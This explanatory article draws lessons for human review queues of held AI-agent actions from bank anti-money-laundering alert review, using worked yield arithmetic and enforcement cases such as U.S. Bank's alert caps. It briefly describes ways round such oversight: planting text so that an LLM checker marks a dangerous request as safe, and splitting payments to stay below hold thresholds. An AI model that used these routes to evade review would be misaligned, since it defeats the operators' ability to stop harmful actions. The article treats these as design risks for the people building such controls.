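# Human review of AI agents' held actions: lessons from bank transaction monitoring

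## How bank alerts and held agent actions are reviewed

An AI agent is a software system that carries out a task over several steps, works out the next step as it goes, and can act on other systems, for example by sending email, changing a database or paying an invoice. Some of these actions are hard or impossible to undo, so organisations that run agents may hold the riskier ones in a queue until a person approves or refuses them. Banks have run similar queues for decades. Their software flags transactions that might be money laundering, their staff review the flagged transactions, and regulators publish reports on banks where this process failed.

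### How an agent's action comes to be held

Many current agents are built around a large language model, the kind of program that also runs chatbots. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a study for the Australian government, describes such an agent as a loop. The model produces a plan, the agent acts using its tools, and the outcome goes back to the model, which plans again. The software that runs this loop and translates the model's output into actions is called the harness. The model's output has no effect outside the agent until the harness turns it into an action such as a payment instruction or a delete command, so an approval checkpoint at that point lets people stop the action before it happens.

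A *held action* is one that an agent has proposed but that will not run until a reviewer releases it. The *hold rule* is the rule or score that determines which actions are held. Amazon Web Services (AWS), the cloud computing company, advises in *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions* that a hold rule combine fixed facts about an action, such as its type and the data it touches, with its circumstances, such as the hour, the origin of the request and how often similar requests have come in. AWS's baseline lets agents read data freely, requires one reviewer for low-risk changes, and requires stricter approval for payments, deletions and messages to outsiders. AWS also advises that fixed code make the final decision, rather than a language model that reads the same untrusted material as the agent, because an attacker could plant text in that material that leads the model to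 mark a dangerous request as safe.

In AWS's *AGENTREL02-BP05 Establish tiered human oversight and approval workflows*, only high-risk or irreversible actions need approval before they run. Medium-risk actions go ahead while an operator receives a notice. They are much like flagged bank transactions, because they have already happened by the time anyone looks at them.

Suppose an agent that handles invoices proposes to pay $40,000 to a supplier the company has never used. The hold rule matches, the workflow pauses, and an approval application puts the request in front of a reviewer. AWS recommends that the request contain a description of the action, the agent's reasoning, an assessment of the impact and a history of what the agent has done so far. The reviewer can then do one of four things:

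- release the payment as it stands;
- refuse it;
- edit it, for instance by correcting the amount, and release the edited version;
- ask for more information, which leaves the payment waiting.

The application passes the decision back to the workflow, which resumes or stops, and a log records who decided and when. This is design advice from a vendor, AWS, which gives no figures on how well reviewers perform under it.

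Many people know a simpler form of approval, the yes-or-no prompt that appears on screen while an agent is working. AWS considers this form suitable where the user of the application is also the approver. *Asynchronous review* is done later, from a queue, by someone who did not watch the agent work. A user who answers a prompt set the task and has some idea of what the agent was just doing, whereas a queue reviewer knows only what the request and the records show and has other items waiting. But the queue reviewer has no stake in finishing the task, and an organisation can train a few reviewers instead of relying on every user's judgement. Bank staff who review alerts work under the same conditions.

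### One bank alert, from rule to report

*Anti-money-laundering* (AML) refers to the legal duties and controls by which banks detect and report suspected criminal money. In the United States, most of these duties come from the Bank Secrecy Act (BSA). Examiners check compliance using a common manual from the Federal Financial Institutions Examination Council (FFIEC), a body of US bank regulators. Its chapter on suspicious activity, *Assessing Compliance with BSA Regulatory Requirements*, sets out the stages of detecting and reporting such activity.

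A bank's review begins with *transaction monitoring*, software that checks customers' transactions against rules or models and flags unusual ones. A rule might flag small cash deposits that total at least $30,000 within fifteen days. If a customer deposits $3,000 in cash eleven times in two weeks, the total is $33,000, and the software raises an *alert*, which is a single flag for a person to review. A model might instead compare a customer's transactions with their past ones or with those of similar customers. Alerts can also come from a bank employee who noticed something odd or from a police inquiry.

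An analyst first compares the deposits with what the bank knows about the customer. If the customer runs a market stall and the sums fit its usual takings, the analyst closes the alert. The FFIEC manual lists other innocent reasons for unusual activity, such as a house sale, an inheritance or a gift. If nothing on file explains the deposits, the alert becomes a *case*, meaning an alert or group of alerts passed on for full investigation. In a small bank one employee may do all of this, while a large bank may have a department for each stage. Software can also control which alerts become cases. At Bank of America, a system grouped related alerts, scored each group and opened a case only at 20 points or more, according to the SEC's *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2026) against the bank's brokerage affiliate, Merrill Lynch.

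The investigator reviews the account history and outside sources, writes down a conclusion and recommends whether to report. An officer or a committee makes the final decision, which the FFIEC manual calls "an inherently subjective judgment." The manual tells examiners to focus on whether the bank's process is sound. Banks do not have to establish that a crime took place, because that is law enforcement's job. The manual also expects banks to write down why they decided against reporting. But the Treasury has since clarified that neither the Bank Secrecy Act nor its regulations require that record, according to JD Supra's *Suspicious Activity Reports*. Auditors may therefore find little written record of some closed cases.

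If the decision is to report, the bank files a *suspicious activity report* (SAR) with the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), a bureau of the US Treasury. Other countries have equivalents. The US rule, eCFR's *Reports by banks of suspicious transactions*, applies to transactions of at least $5,000, alone or combined, where the bank "knows, suspects, or has reason to suspect" that the money comes from crime, that the customer is trying to evade the reporting laws, or that the transaction has no apparent lawful purpose and no reasonable explanation. It also covers attempted transactions. The law sets the $5,000 floor, but each bank chooses the amounts and scores at which its software raises an alert. A bill described by the Senate Banking Committee (2025) would double the floor to $10,000, and FinCEN's director told lawmakers in July 2026 that Treasury officials may change the floor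 themselves (Roland, 2026, *US FinCEN chief pressed by lawmakers of both parties*).

The bank has 30 calendar days to file a report, or up to 60 if it has no suspect. The clock starts on "initial detection" of facts that may justify a report. The FFIEC interprets this as the point when someone has carried out an appropriate review and concluded that the activity is suspicious, not when software flags the transaction. Its manual sets no fixed deadline for the review, only a "reasonable period of time" that varies with the circumstances. A bank could in principle file every report within 30 days of detection while its alerts sat unread for months, so on-time filing is poor evidence that a bank reviews its alerts promptly.

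After filing, the bank keeps its records for five years and is not allowed to tell the customer that a report exists. If the deposits continue, it reviews the account again after 90 days and files another report within 120 days of the last one. These steps do not by themselves stop the customer from using the account. The bank may close it, but police sometimes ask a bank to keep a suspect's account open.

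### Terms for judging a queue

A *false alert* is an alert, or a held action, that turns out to be harmless. *Yield* is the share of reviewed items that turn out to need action. If staff review 1,000 alerts and file 50 SARs, the yield is 5%. In an agent queue, the natural equivalent is the share of held actions that reviewers refuse or correct. Yield does not measure harm directly in either setting. Bank staff can file a SAR on suspicion without confirming a crime, and some of the 950 alerts they closed may have involved crimes they missed.

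The *threshold* is the score or amount above which an item goes to a person for review. No one reviews items below it, so some banks run a *below-threshold test*, in which they review a sample of items just under the threshold to learn what they are missing. *Automatic closing* is when software dismisses an alert or releases a held action without human review. A *backlog* is the set of items still waiting after their review was due.

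A *look-back* is a later examination of items that staff closed or never reviewed, often on a regulator's order. A *seeded item* is a test item with a known right answer, placed in the queue without the reviewer's knowledge. Both are checks on reviewers' work and can expose *perfunctory review*, in which a reviewer records a decision without really examining the item. AWS calls these decisions "rubber-stamp approvals" and expects them wherever an organisation sends every agent action to a person.

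### Where the two queues match and where they differ

| | Point | Bank alert | Held agent action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Match | Real harm | Rare among transactions | Rare among actions, if the agent mostly works as intended |
| Match | False alerts | Many | Many, if the hold rule is cautious |
| Match | Feedback on decisions | Late or missing | Late or missing, above all for refusals |
| Match | People who adapt to the rules | Customers who split cash deposits | Users or attackers who shape a request to avoid a hold |
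| Differ | Timing | Mostly after the transaction | Before the action |
| Differ | Decision | Whether to report a suspicion | Whether to permit an act |
| Differ | Cost of delay | None to the customer | Work stops |

People have been adapting to review rules for longer in banking than with AI agents. US banks must report cash transactions above $10,000, so some customers break a larger sum into pieces that stay at or below that figure, a practice called structuring. In its guidance, NCUA (2025), the regulator of US credit unions, asks institutions to design their programmes to detect it. The FFIEC manual gives the example of a bank whose filter for structuring reacts only to daily cash above $10,000, and so misses a launderer who keeps each day's total at or below that amount. A hold rule with a fixed dollar limit has the same weakness. Anyone who learns that payments over $10,000 wait for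 approval can ask the agent to make two payments of $6,000 instead of one of $12,000, perhaps only to avoid the wait.

The two kinds of review are less alike in the feedback reviewers get. A bank analyst who closes an alert may never learn whether the customer was a criminal. One who recommends a report may not learn either, because someone else investigates. The reviewer of an agent's actions gets somewhat more feedback, since somebody will probably complain if a released action deletes the wrong records. But a refused action never runs, so the reviewer cannot tell from what happens afterward whether the refusal prevented harm or only blocked harmless work.

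A flagged bank transaction has usually gone through by the time anyone reads the alert, unless it is a payment the bank holds before release. If the analyst wrongly closes the alert, a look-back can still recover much of the review's value, because the bank can file the report late and the police can still use it. A look-back over released agent actions can find a bad payment or a deleted database, but the damage happened when the action was released. Errors made in a hurry therefore matter more in an agent queue than we would expect from the banks' record.

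The two decisions also carry different risks for whoever makes them. US law protects banks from civil liability for filing a SAR, and filing requires only suspicion, so a bank in doubt can safely report. A reviewer of held actions has no equally safe option, because releasing a doubtful action risks harm and refusing it stops work that was probably legitimate. Delay is also a problem, and AWS lists agents stalling indefinitely because no reviewer is available as a common fault of approval systems. Slow review of bank alerts mainly affects the investigators who receive the report late, and the customer may never notice. Bank practice is therefore a better guide to how reviewers miss things than to how long an item can reasonably wait.

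### Reading enforcement orders as evidence

Much of what outsiders know about failures in bank queues comes from enforcement orders, in which a regulator sets out what a bank did wrong and imposes a penalty or a programme of repairs. These orders can include details that a firm would not normally publish. The SEC's order on Merrill Lynch, for example, gives the score at which the software opened a case, the dates when that score applied, and the results of the firm's own sampling of items below it.

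Many orders are also settlements, and what the bank concedes varies from one regulator to another. Three orders concerning the Bank of America group show the range. In the December 2024 *Consent Order* from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, the bank "neither admits nor denies" the findings, which fill six short paragraphs, and consents in part to avoid the cost of proceedings. Merrill Lynch settled with the SEC in June 2026 without admitting the findings, except on jurisdiction. Later in 2026, Bank of America admitted both the facts and the violations in FinCEN's *Consent Order Imposing Civil Money Penalty*. The brokerage UBS Financial Services did the same in a separate 2026 FinCEN order with the same title.

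An admitted fact deserves more weight than one a bank declined to contest, though a bank may accept wording it dislikes to close a matter. Bank of America admitted wilfulness only in the sense used in civil enforcement, which covers reckless disregard and wilful blindness and does not require anyone to have known that the conduct broke the law. The three orders concern one corporate group over overlapping years, so counting each order as a separate failure would count some breakdowns more than once.

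Enforcement orders are weak evidence of how common failure is, because they reach so few banks. FinCEN counts 8,988 banks among the institutions under one of its rules, according to Gayed's (2026) investor newsletter *FinCEN Just Moved to Kill a Form Banks File 5 Million Times*. FinCEN's own list, *Enforcement Actions*, includes twelve banks and credit unions in matters numbered 2016 to 2025, or roughly one for every 750 banks over ten years. FinCEN is only one of several enforcers. In 2025 it concluded two AML actions, neither against a bank, while other regulators, state officials and the Justice Department concluded an estimated 35, according to Mondaq's *FinCEN issues proposed rule revising the AML program requirements for financial institutions*. Even if all 35 had involved separate banks, they would have reached fewer than one bank in 250.

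The other banks' queues do not necessarily work well. The OCC's order on Bank of America mentions a deficiency that the OCC had already reported to the bank and that the bank had not adequately corrected. Nobody outside the agencies can tell how many banks fixed a fault after such a warning and never appeared in an order, or how many have faults that no examiner has found.

Regulators also choose their cases. FinCEN's director said in 2014 that the bureau would act on "pervasive and systemic, or egregious, failures", and a rule proposed in April 2026 would write a similar standard into regulation, according to McGuireWoods' *Old wine new bottles* (2026). The Federal Reserve proposed a matching approach in July, and enforcement in the third quarter of 2026 focused particularly on repeat offenders, according to Morrison Foerster's *The Anti-Money Laundering Quarterly* (2026). The public record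 therefore largely omits small faults that banks caught early and what the banks did to catch them. An enforcement order can establish that a bank set a threshold too high or employed too few investigators, and often what followed. But it has no comparison group, so it cannot show how many banks with the same threshold or staffing had no serious failures.

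## Estimating how many held actions will be harmless

When harmful actions are rare, most of the actions a hold rule stops will be harmless, even if the rule is good. Suppose a company's agents take 100,000 actions a day, of which 20 are harmful, and the hold rule catches 90% of the harmful actions and flags 1% of the harmless ones. Reviewers then receive 18 harmful actions and about 1,000 harmless ones, so about 1.8% of the held actions are harmful.

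### From base rate to yield

The estimate needs three numbers. The *base rate* (b) is the share of all actions that are harmful, here 20 in 100,000, or 0.02%. The *detection rate* (d) is the share of harmful actions that the rule holds, and the *false-flag rate* (f) is the share of harmless actions that it holds. Harmful held actions therefore make up b × d of all actions, and harmless held actions make up (1 − b) × f. Yield is the first quantity divided by the sum of both:

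yield = (b × d) / (b × d + (1 − b) × f)

In the example this is 0.00018 / (0.00018 + 0.009998), or about 0.018. Changing one or two inputs at a time gives very different queues:

| Change to the example | Held per day | Harmful among them | Yield | Harmful actions not held |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,018 | 18 | 1.8% | 2 |
| False-flag rate cut to 0.1% | 118 | 18 | 15% | 2 |
| Detection rate raised to 100% | 1,020 | 20 | 2.0% | 0 |
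| 200 harmful actions a day | 1,178 | 180 | 15% | 20 |
| Detection rate 50%, false-flag rate 0.01% | 20 | 10 | 50% | 10 |

Detecting every harmful action would barely raise the share of held actions that are harmful, while a tenfold cut in false flags would raise it from 1.8% to 15%. Harmless actions outnumber harmful ones by about 5,000 to 1, so even a low rate of false flags fills the queue with harmless actions. At the original detection rate, the rule could flag only about one in 5,500 harmless actions if half the held actions were to be harmful.

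A new operator will not know the base rate but can predict the size of the queue without it. When harm is this rare, the share of all actions that the rule holds is close to the false-flag rate (1.018% against 1%), so running the rule for a week without stopping anything gives a fair idea of how many items will arrive. The yield does depend on the base rate, so it is worth calculating for several guesses at that rate. With 2 harmful actions a day, the yield would be about 0.2%.

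### Yield, false-alert rate and miss rate

The *false-alert rate* is the share of reviewed items that turn out to be harmless. It is 100% minus the yield, so 98.2% in the example. Banks usually call it the "false positive rate". *The Future of Transaction Monitoring* (Redhead, 2021) defines that as the proportion of alerts that investigators find neither unusual nor suspicious. Statisticians use the same phrase for the false-flag rate, which is 1% in the example. A vendor and its customer could therefore correctly report false positive rates of 1% and 98.2% for the same rule.

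The *miss rate* is the share of harmful actions that nobody stops. The rule in the example fails to hold 2 of the 20 harmful actions, so the miss rate is at least 10%. It rises if reviewers release any of the other 18 by mistake.

A detector can have both a high yield and a very high miss rate. *Detecting Money Laundering in Rwandan Mobile Money* (2026) compared detectors on 1.43 million artificial transactions, with every instance of laundering labeled. One machine-learning model raised 72 alerts, of which 64 were correct, for a yield of 89%. It missed 1,633 laundering transactions, or 96% of them. A simple rule that flagged very large and cross-border payments raised about 150,000 alerts, for a yield of about 0.35%, but it caught 525 laundering transactions, about eight times as many as the model. A manager who looked only at yield would have picked the model. The miss rates could be calculated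 only because the data were artificial.

### Where the banks' "95% false" comes from

People who write about AML often repeat that 90% to 95% or more of bank alerts are false. A recent example is *Under AMLA, 95% false positives become a regulator's problem* (Irwin, 2026), an opinion piece by a software vendor's executive. Academic papers also repeat such figures. *Machine Learning in Transaction Monitoring* (2022), a case study of one bank, takes "over 90%" from an earlier paper, and *Fighting Money Laundering with Statistics and Machine Learning* (Jensen and Iosifidis, 2022) cites another source for its statement that over 98% of alarms can be false.

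Redhead collected industry estimates of the share of alerts that are false positives from four consultancies, PwC (2010), Bain (2018), EY (2018) and McKinsey (*The investigator-centered approach to financial crime*, 2020). McKinsey puts the share above 90% for most banks, in an unsourced footnote. Redhead's own range is wider, roughly 70% to 95%, and the people he interviewed most often said 80% to 90%. They also said that 2% to 10% of alerts lead to a report, though two had seen 20% to 30%.

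The estimates differ partly because sources count different alerts as false. EY's survey, which mostly covered European operations, grouped alerts by outcome. In retail banking, 14% led to a SAR, 9.1% deserved investigation but didn't lead to one, 1.1% came from data errors, and staff closed 75.7% at the first check. The false-alert rate is 76% if only alerts closed at the first check count as false, and 86% if every alert without a SAR does. For banks' markets businesses, which trade securities, the corresponding rates are 85% and 99.8%.

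The most reliable count comes from the Bank Policy Institute's *Getting to Effectiveness*, a 2018 survey of nineteen large US banks by their trade group. In 2017 those banks reviewed about 16 million alerts and filed over 640,000 suspicious activity reports (SARs), or about 4 for every 100 alerts. This ratio only approximates the share of alerts that led to a SAR, because banks also file SARs on tips from their own staff and may combine several alerts in one report.

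Newer figures are narrower or harder to interpret. US institutions filed 4.7 million SARs in fiscal year 2024, according to a FinCEN review reported by the ABA Banking Journal, but without the number of alerts, we can't calculate what share led to a SAR. In Liminal's *The State of AML Compliance in 2026* (2026), a market-research survey, only a quarter of banks put their false positive rate above 40%. This is so far from the usual 90% that the respondents may have been counting something else.

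*Detection, Attribution, Narration* (2026) describes a better-documented exception, a system for finding money mules (people whose accounts criminals use to pass money along). In one month of live use with three analysts, its yield was 89%, compared with 61% for the rules it replaced. Even the old rules' yield was far above the industry's usual figure. But the result covers only one kind of crime over one month, and the system could have had a higher yield without finding more mules.

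Even good software can have a false-alert rate of 95% when laundering is rare. *Realistic Synthetic Financial Transactions for Anti-Money Laundering Models* (2023) describes an artificial data set in which one transaction in 1,750 is laundering. At that base rate, the detector from the worked example would have a yield of about 5%. The paper also cites a large Italian bank where certain laundering patterns accounted for about one transaction in 21,000, which would give a yield of about 0.4%. These comparisons are rough because real alerts often concern whole accounts, but they suggest that an operator should not expect a much better yield from an agent queue just because its hold rule is newer.

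### Why banks cannot measure what they miss

Bank records show what staff decided about a customer, but usually not whether the customer was actually laundering money. Jensen, Ferwerda and colleagues (2023), in *A synthetic data set to benchmark anti-money laundering methods*, used 20,000 alerts from the Danish bank Spar Nord, which staff had either reported or dismissed. Data from the Norwegian bank DNB, used in *Self-Organising Map Based Framework for Investigating Accounts Suspected of Money Laundering*, mark the cases that the compliance team investigated thoroughly, but do not include the authorities' later findings on whether those cases were laundering.

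The false-alert rate a bank can measure is thus the share of alerts that its analysts decided not to report. If analysts carelessly close more alerts, that rate goes up and the software looks worse. Likewise, if reviewers of the agent queue in the worked example wrongly released 6 of the 18 harmful actions, the recorded yield would fall from 1.8% to 1.2%, and the hold rule would appear to be at fault.

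Other kinds of financial crime give banks better feedback than money laundering does. A bank's monitoring specialist told Redhead that in fraud "the customer rings you up", but that "launderers don't leave a calling card." Jensen and Iosifidis point out that laundering has no direct victims and can stay hidden for longer than card fraud. US police also have no mechanism for telling a bank whether its suspicious activity report produced a lead, according to a paper quoted in Money Laundering News' *U.K. Think Tank Report Criticizes International AML Reporting Regimes*.

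The closest thing banks get to feedback on a report is a follow-up inquiry. Among banks in the Bank Policy Institute's survey that tracked these inquiries, a median of 4% of SARs drew one. This figure is separate from the 4% of alerts that led to a report. In 2018, Greg Baer told senators that fewer than 10% of SARs led to any follow-up (*Testimony of Greg Baer*). Such figures understate how much police use the reports, since an investigator can read one without contacting the bank. Redhead cites a 2017 Europol survey in which about 10% of reports had immediate investigative value, while most were kept for possible later use.

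The miss rate is even harder to measure, because no bank knows how much laundering passed through it. A look-back can prove that a bank missed some cases, but it cannot count the ones that remain undetected. In U.S. Bank's look-back, about 9% of the extra alerts led to SARs, according to *Manhattan U.S. Attorney Announces Criminal Charges Against U.S. Bancorp* (U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of New York, 2018).

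### When an agent's operator can learn more

An operator of AI agents can count some of the harmful actions that the rule failed to hold, because a wrong payment or deletion usually leads to a complaint or a failure. If the operator logs every action and whether the rule held it, they can trace the harm back to the action that caused it. Other harms, like laundering, are hard to notice. An agent might email customer data to an outsider or loosen an access setting, and nobody might notice for months. The count from complaints and failures is therefore a minimum, and it is most reliable for payments and deletions.

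Turan (2026) is less hopeful in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, arguing that whether an agent's action is too risky to run unreviewed is a subjective judgement, whereas someone can eventually verify whether a bank transaction was fraudulent. He had a language model play three reviewers, one cautious, one pragmatic and one strict about compliance, and label the same 125 actions. Their agreement was moderate, at 0.52 on a scale where 1 is complete agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. The pragmatic reviewer labelled 87 actions safe and the cautious one only 45. Simulated reviewers are weak evidence about people, and Turan chose many of the actions because they were hard to judge. He is right that deciding in advance whether to hold an action is subjective, but some outcomes, such as whether a payment reached the right supplier, are matters of fact.

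For harms that nobody would notice, the operator could review a random sample of released actions, but harmful actions are so rare that the sample would have to be very large. In the worked example, 2 of about 98,980 released actions are harmful, so a reviewer would have to read nearly 50,000 to expect to find one. Finding none in a smaller sample establishes little. By a standard statistical rule, if a random sample of n items contains no harmful ones, the true share is probably (with 95% confidence) below 3/n. A sample of 3,000 with no harmful actions would still allow a harmful share of up to 0.1%, or about 99 of the actions released that day. With 18 harmful actions caught, the miss rate could be anywhere from zero to about 85%.

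### How many false alerts to accept

Accepting many false alerts can be justified because a miss can cost far more than a review. If each review costs $5, the 1,018 reviews in the example cost about $5,090 a day, or roughly $280 for each harmful action found. Spending $280 is worthwhile to stop a wrongful payment of $40,000, but not to stop a clumsy internal email.

Police make a similar argument for keeping large numbers of bank reports. Over 87% of the cases that US tax investigators recommended for prosecution over two years had a related Bank Secrecy Act filing, according to the ABA Banking Journal, and 16% to 40% of FBI investigations, depending on the crime, had links to SARs or cash reports. These figures are compatible with the low follow-up rates that banks complain about, because they are percentages of investigations, while the banks' figures are percentages of reports. They also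 overstate how useful the reports are. Institutions filed 20.5 million cash reports in a single year, so many suspects would have had one on file whether or not it helped. Still, law enforcement agencies were concerned about losing reports when GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, looked in 2020 at proposals to double the reporting thresholds, which would have cut SARs by 21%.

Critics reply that the burden falls on everyone whose activity is innocent and on the staff who must check it. In EY's survey, 67% of investigators worked on first checks and only 22% on detailed investigation. The US Treasury Secretary, announcing FinCEN's proposed rule in April 2026, criticised judging banks "by the volume of paperwork". The objection is stronger for agents, because each of the 1,000 harmless actions must also wait for review, and a long run of harmless actions can make reviewers less attentive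 to the 18 that matter.

The choice depends on how much worse a miss is than a false alert, and putting a number on that makes the disagreement easier to settle. Turan counts letting through an action that should have been blocked as 50 times as bad as a false alert. On his 125 actions, the best policy by that measure was to hold almost everything, and avoiding every miss meant flagging nearly all the safe actions too. However, two-thirds of those actions needed approval or blocking. With the same weight in the worked example, catching 18 harmful actions justifies 900 false alerts. The rule produces about 1,000, so the queue does slightly more harm than good. If the false-flag rate fell to 0.1%, the rule would produce only about 100 false alerts for the same 18 catches. Holding all 100,000 actions would catch two more harmful actions than the original queue but add nearly 99,000 false alerts.

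## Setting the threshold for holding an action

A lower threshold stops more harmful actions but also sends more harmless ones to reviewers. An operator can set it by working out how risky an action must be to justify a review, or by working out how many actions the reviewers can handle. Authorities have penalised several large banks for setting the number of alerts according to staffing.

### Thresholds based on risk and thresholds based on staffing

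Suppose the hold rule estimates the probability p that an action is harmful. Let c be the cost of a review, including the delay to harmless work, and L the loss if a harmful action runs. Let r be the chance that a reviewer who sees a harmful action stops it. A review is worthwhile when p × r × L is greater than c, so the break-even probability is:

p* = c / (r × L)

If a review costs $5, a wrong payment costs $40,000 and reviewers catch every wrong payment, holding a payment is worthwhile when the chance that it is wrong exceeds 1 in 8,000. If reviewers stop only half the wrong payments they see, this break-even probability rises to 1 in 4,000. For an internal email that could do $100 of damage, it is 1 in 20 even with perfect reviewers. A single threshold for all actions will therefore be too high for payments or too low for emails.

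Most hold rules produce a score, not a probability, so the operator has to sample actions at different scores to learn how many are harmful. The number of reviewers affects the formula only by changing r, since overloaded reviewers may miss more harmful actions.

A threshold based on staffing depends on how many actions reviewers can handle. If they can handle 500 a day, the software sends them the 500 with the highest scores, and the score of the 500th becomes the threshold. The threshold therefore changes with the number of actions the agents take. If that number doubles and the mix of actions stays the same, half the actions that would previously have been held now run without review, although they are just as risky.

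This method is tempting because managers usually fix the number of reviewers well in advance, while the number of alerts changes daily. A capped queue also looks healthy because it has no backlog and its yield is usually good, since it contains the highest-scoring actions. However, its records omit the actions that the cap excludes.

The FFIEC manual tells US examiners to check that a bank has enough staff, and adds that the volume of alerts "should not be tailored solely to meet existing staffing levels". The word "solely" allows a bank to take staffing into account. The FFIEC also expects managers to document their thresholds, explain why they suit the bank's risks and test them periodically.

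### How U.S. Bank capped its alerts

U.S. Bank, the fifth largest bank in the United States, limited its number of alerts based on its staffing levels for at least five years. The fullest account is the *Statement of Facts* from the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York. The bank's parent company agreed that the statement was true.

The bank began using monitoring software called SearchSpace in April 2004. One part of it, Security Blanket, scored transactions each month by how unusual they were for the customer. The bank set Security Blanket to produce a fixed number of alerts a month, as the vendor recommended. The bank also ran 22 rules, which it called Queries, and capped the number of alerts from the six that usually raised the most.

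Between 2004 and 2009, while the bank was growing, it cut the Security Blanket limit from 1,500 alerts a month to 500. In internal memoranda, it usually justified the cuts by saying that investigators would find more suspicious activity by working on Queries. But the bank had also capped the busiest Queries, and for several wire transfer rules its staff chose which alerts to review. This weakened the case for moving investigators, which depended on their reviewing what the Queries found. In June 2013, the wire report listed over 57,000 customers, possibly with some duplicates, and staff reviewed fewer than 100 of them.

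In 2012 the bank had more than $340 billion in assets and 32 investigators, or 30 according to FinCEN's *Assessment of Civil Money Penalty* (2018). As early as 2005, the bank had described its alert limits in internal documents as "increasingly based on staffing levels" and listed this as a risk. In December 2009 the bank's AML officer warned the chief compliance officer that the year's SARs would be 47% above the 2007 level and law enforcement inquiries 123% above it, while staffing had grown by 15.6%. The AML officer sent a similar memo the following April, and several months later the bank hired two investigators.

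The staff shortage also kept the bank from adding alerts that were justified without a score. In July 2010 employees proposed reviewing the accounts of customers named in subpoenas and other legal demands. They expected these reviews to produce 340 alerts a month. The AML officer replied that this was impractical until the bank had enough staff. The bank adopted neither this proposal nor a narrower one covering only grand jury subpoenas.

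A new AML officer arrived in 2012 and ordered an end to the limit on Security Blanket. In February 2013 the bank replaced the limit with fixed score thresholds, but it chose scores that would produce about 500 alerts a month. The monthly total then ranged from 380 to 610. A score threshold can therefore still be a staffing cap, so an auditor has to find out how the organization chose it. One warning sign is a queue that stays the same size while the monitored activity grows. An operator of AI agents can check for this by plotting held actions against all actions each week.

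### What U.S. Bank found below its thresholds

From at least 2007, U.S. Bank ran below-threshold tests on several Queries. Each month its staff reviewed a small sample of items that had missed the threshold by less than 10%. By October 2009 they had tested 47 items, and 17 had led to a suspicious activity report (SAR). The AML officer's memo gave the rate as 26%, but 17 out of 47 is 36%. In November 2011 the employee in charge of the tests reported that the rates on four Queries had averaged between 30% and 80% over the past year. The U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York describes the rates as regularly above 25% and as high as 80%.

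Large US banks averaged about 4 SARs per 100 alerts, so U.S. Bank was ignoring items far more suspicious than a typical alert. The sample of 47 was small, but by the usual statistical method the true rate was probably between 24% and 50%, and even the low end of that range is about six times the average.

The committee that set the thresholds wanted to lower them but had no investigators for the extra alerts. In April 2012 the bank stopped the tests. According to the minutes, most of the suspicious customers found below the threshold would eventually rise above it and be reviewed then. The employee who proposed this argument admitted that it rested on a small sample, in which fewer than half the customers had risen above the threshold. The *Statement of Facts* says the bank really stopped the tests because they kept finding a problem it was not fixing. The bank also hid the caps from the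 OCC, and FinCEN later penalised an executive who had received warnings about staffing.

The argument in the minutes is somewhat convincing for banks, because a customer who keeps laundering money may trigger a later alert. It is much less convincing for agents, because a wrong payment that scores just under the threshold goes out that day, and holding a similar payment later will not recover the money.

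After the OCC intervened, the bank re-examined past transactions. This look-back produced 24,179 new alerts and 2,121 SARs, a yield of about 9%, covering some $719 million in transactions. It was really a set of reviews, most covering six months and each addressing a different fault, as FinCEN's breakdown makes clear:

| Review | Period examined | Late SARs | Value of transactions |
|---|---|---|---|
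| Alert caps | Several six-month periods, July 2012 to June 2014 | 987 | Over $220 million |
| Queries, separate review | September 2015 to February 2016 | 541 | Over $90 million |
| Transfers through a money transmitter | January to June 2014 | 431 | Over $12 million |
| High-risk customers and cash vault services | May 2014 to April 2015 | 162 | Over $380 million |

Fewer than half the late SARs came from the review of alert caps, and that review's count also included the effect of broader Queries. But the caps lasted at least five years and the reviews covered only parts of that time, so the total number of missed SARs was probably much higher.

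The look-back's 9% yield is far below the 30% to 80% in the earlier tests, probably because the tests sampled items just under the threshold on four Queries, while the look-back covered many more kinds of activity. An operator should not assume that the yield just below a threshold applies to everything further below it.

The U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York's *Complaint* (2018) gives further estimates from a consultant the bank hired in 2014. Of 68 accounts that Queries had flagged but the caps had excluded, 26 (38%) showed unusual activity for which the consultant could find no reasonable explanation. For Security Blanket, the figure was 21 of 97 (22%). The consultant also estimated that a monthly limit of 1,000 alerts instead of 500 would have led to 561 more SARs between April 2006 and December 2008. If the bank had reached the higher limit every month, it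 would have reviewed 16,500 more alerts, and about 3.4% of them would have led to SARs. That rate is close to the average for large banks, so the lower limit excluded alerts about as useful as those other large banks were reviewing.

By 2018 U.S. Bank had 228 people whose work included investigating alerts, about seven times as many as in 2012. The earlier limit on its capacity had been largely budgetary.

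### The 90-day rule

U.S. Bank also suppressed repeat alerts. After a Query raised an alert on an account, no Query would raise another on it for 90 days, whatever the new score and even if the first alert had led to a SAR. According to the *Complaint*, the consultant estimated that for three Queries in 2013 alone, this rule kept as many as 6,000 "productive" alerts from investigators. FinCEN puts the number at about 6,888. These figures can't be added to the look-back's total, because a productive alert does not necessarily lead to a SAR and several could concern the same customer.

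Suppressing some repeat alerts is sensible, since an investigator gains little from seeing the same market stall's deposits every week. The mistake was to base the suppression only on the date of the last alert. Agent operators face the same choice when reviewers tire of approving near-identical requests. If an operator stops holding payments to any supplier that a reviewer has approved in the past 90 days, a fraudster who gets one small invoice approved can then have a large one paid without review.

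A safer exemption would apply only if the reviewer had found the earlier action harmless and the later action was of the same type, to the same account and for no larger amount. Exempt actions also need to be sampled, because they are released despite their high scores and a test of low-scoring actions would miss them.

### Merrill Lynch and ING

Merrill Lynch relied on Bank of America's system, which opened a case when a group of alerts scored at least 20 points. Nobody investigated groups below 20. Related alerts could raise a group's score, but if the score did not rise, the alerts expired after 13 months. Both firms regularly reviewed samples from below the threshold. According to the SEC, these samples showed from at least April 2020 that some groups under 20 were likely to lead to suspicious activity reports (SARs). In some instances, the SAR yield was higher than for groups above the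 threshold.

The firms kept the threshold until December 2023. Merrill failed to file suspicious activity reports on hundreds of millions of dollars in transactions, and later filed many of them after a retrospective review. It paid a $7.5 million penalty.

If the score ranks risk correctly, yield should fall as the score falls. A higher yield below the threshold than above it is therefore evidence that the score is wrong as well as the threshold. When some low-scoring groups have high yields, lowering the threshold will bring them in along with many harmless ones. Raising the scores of only the high-yield groups would add fewer reviews.

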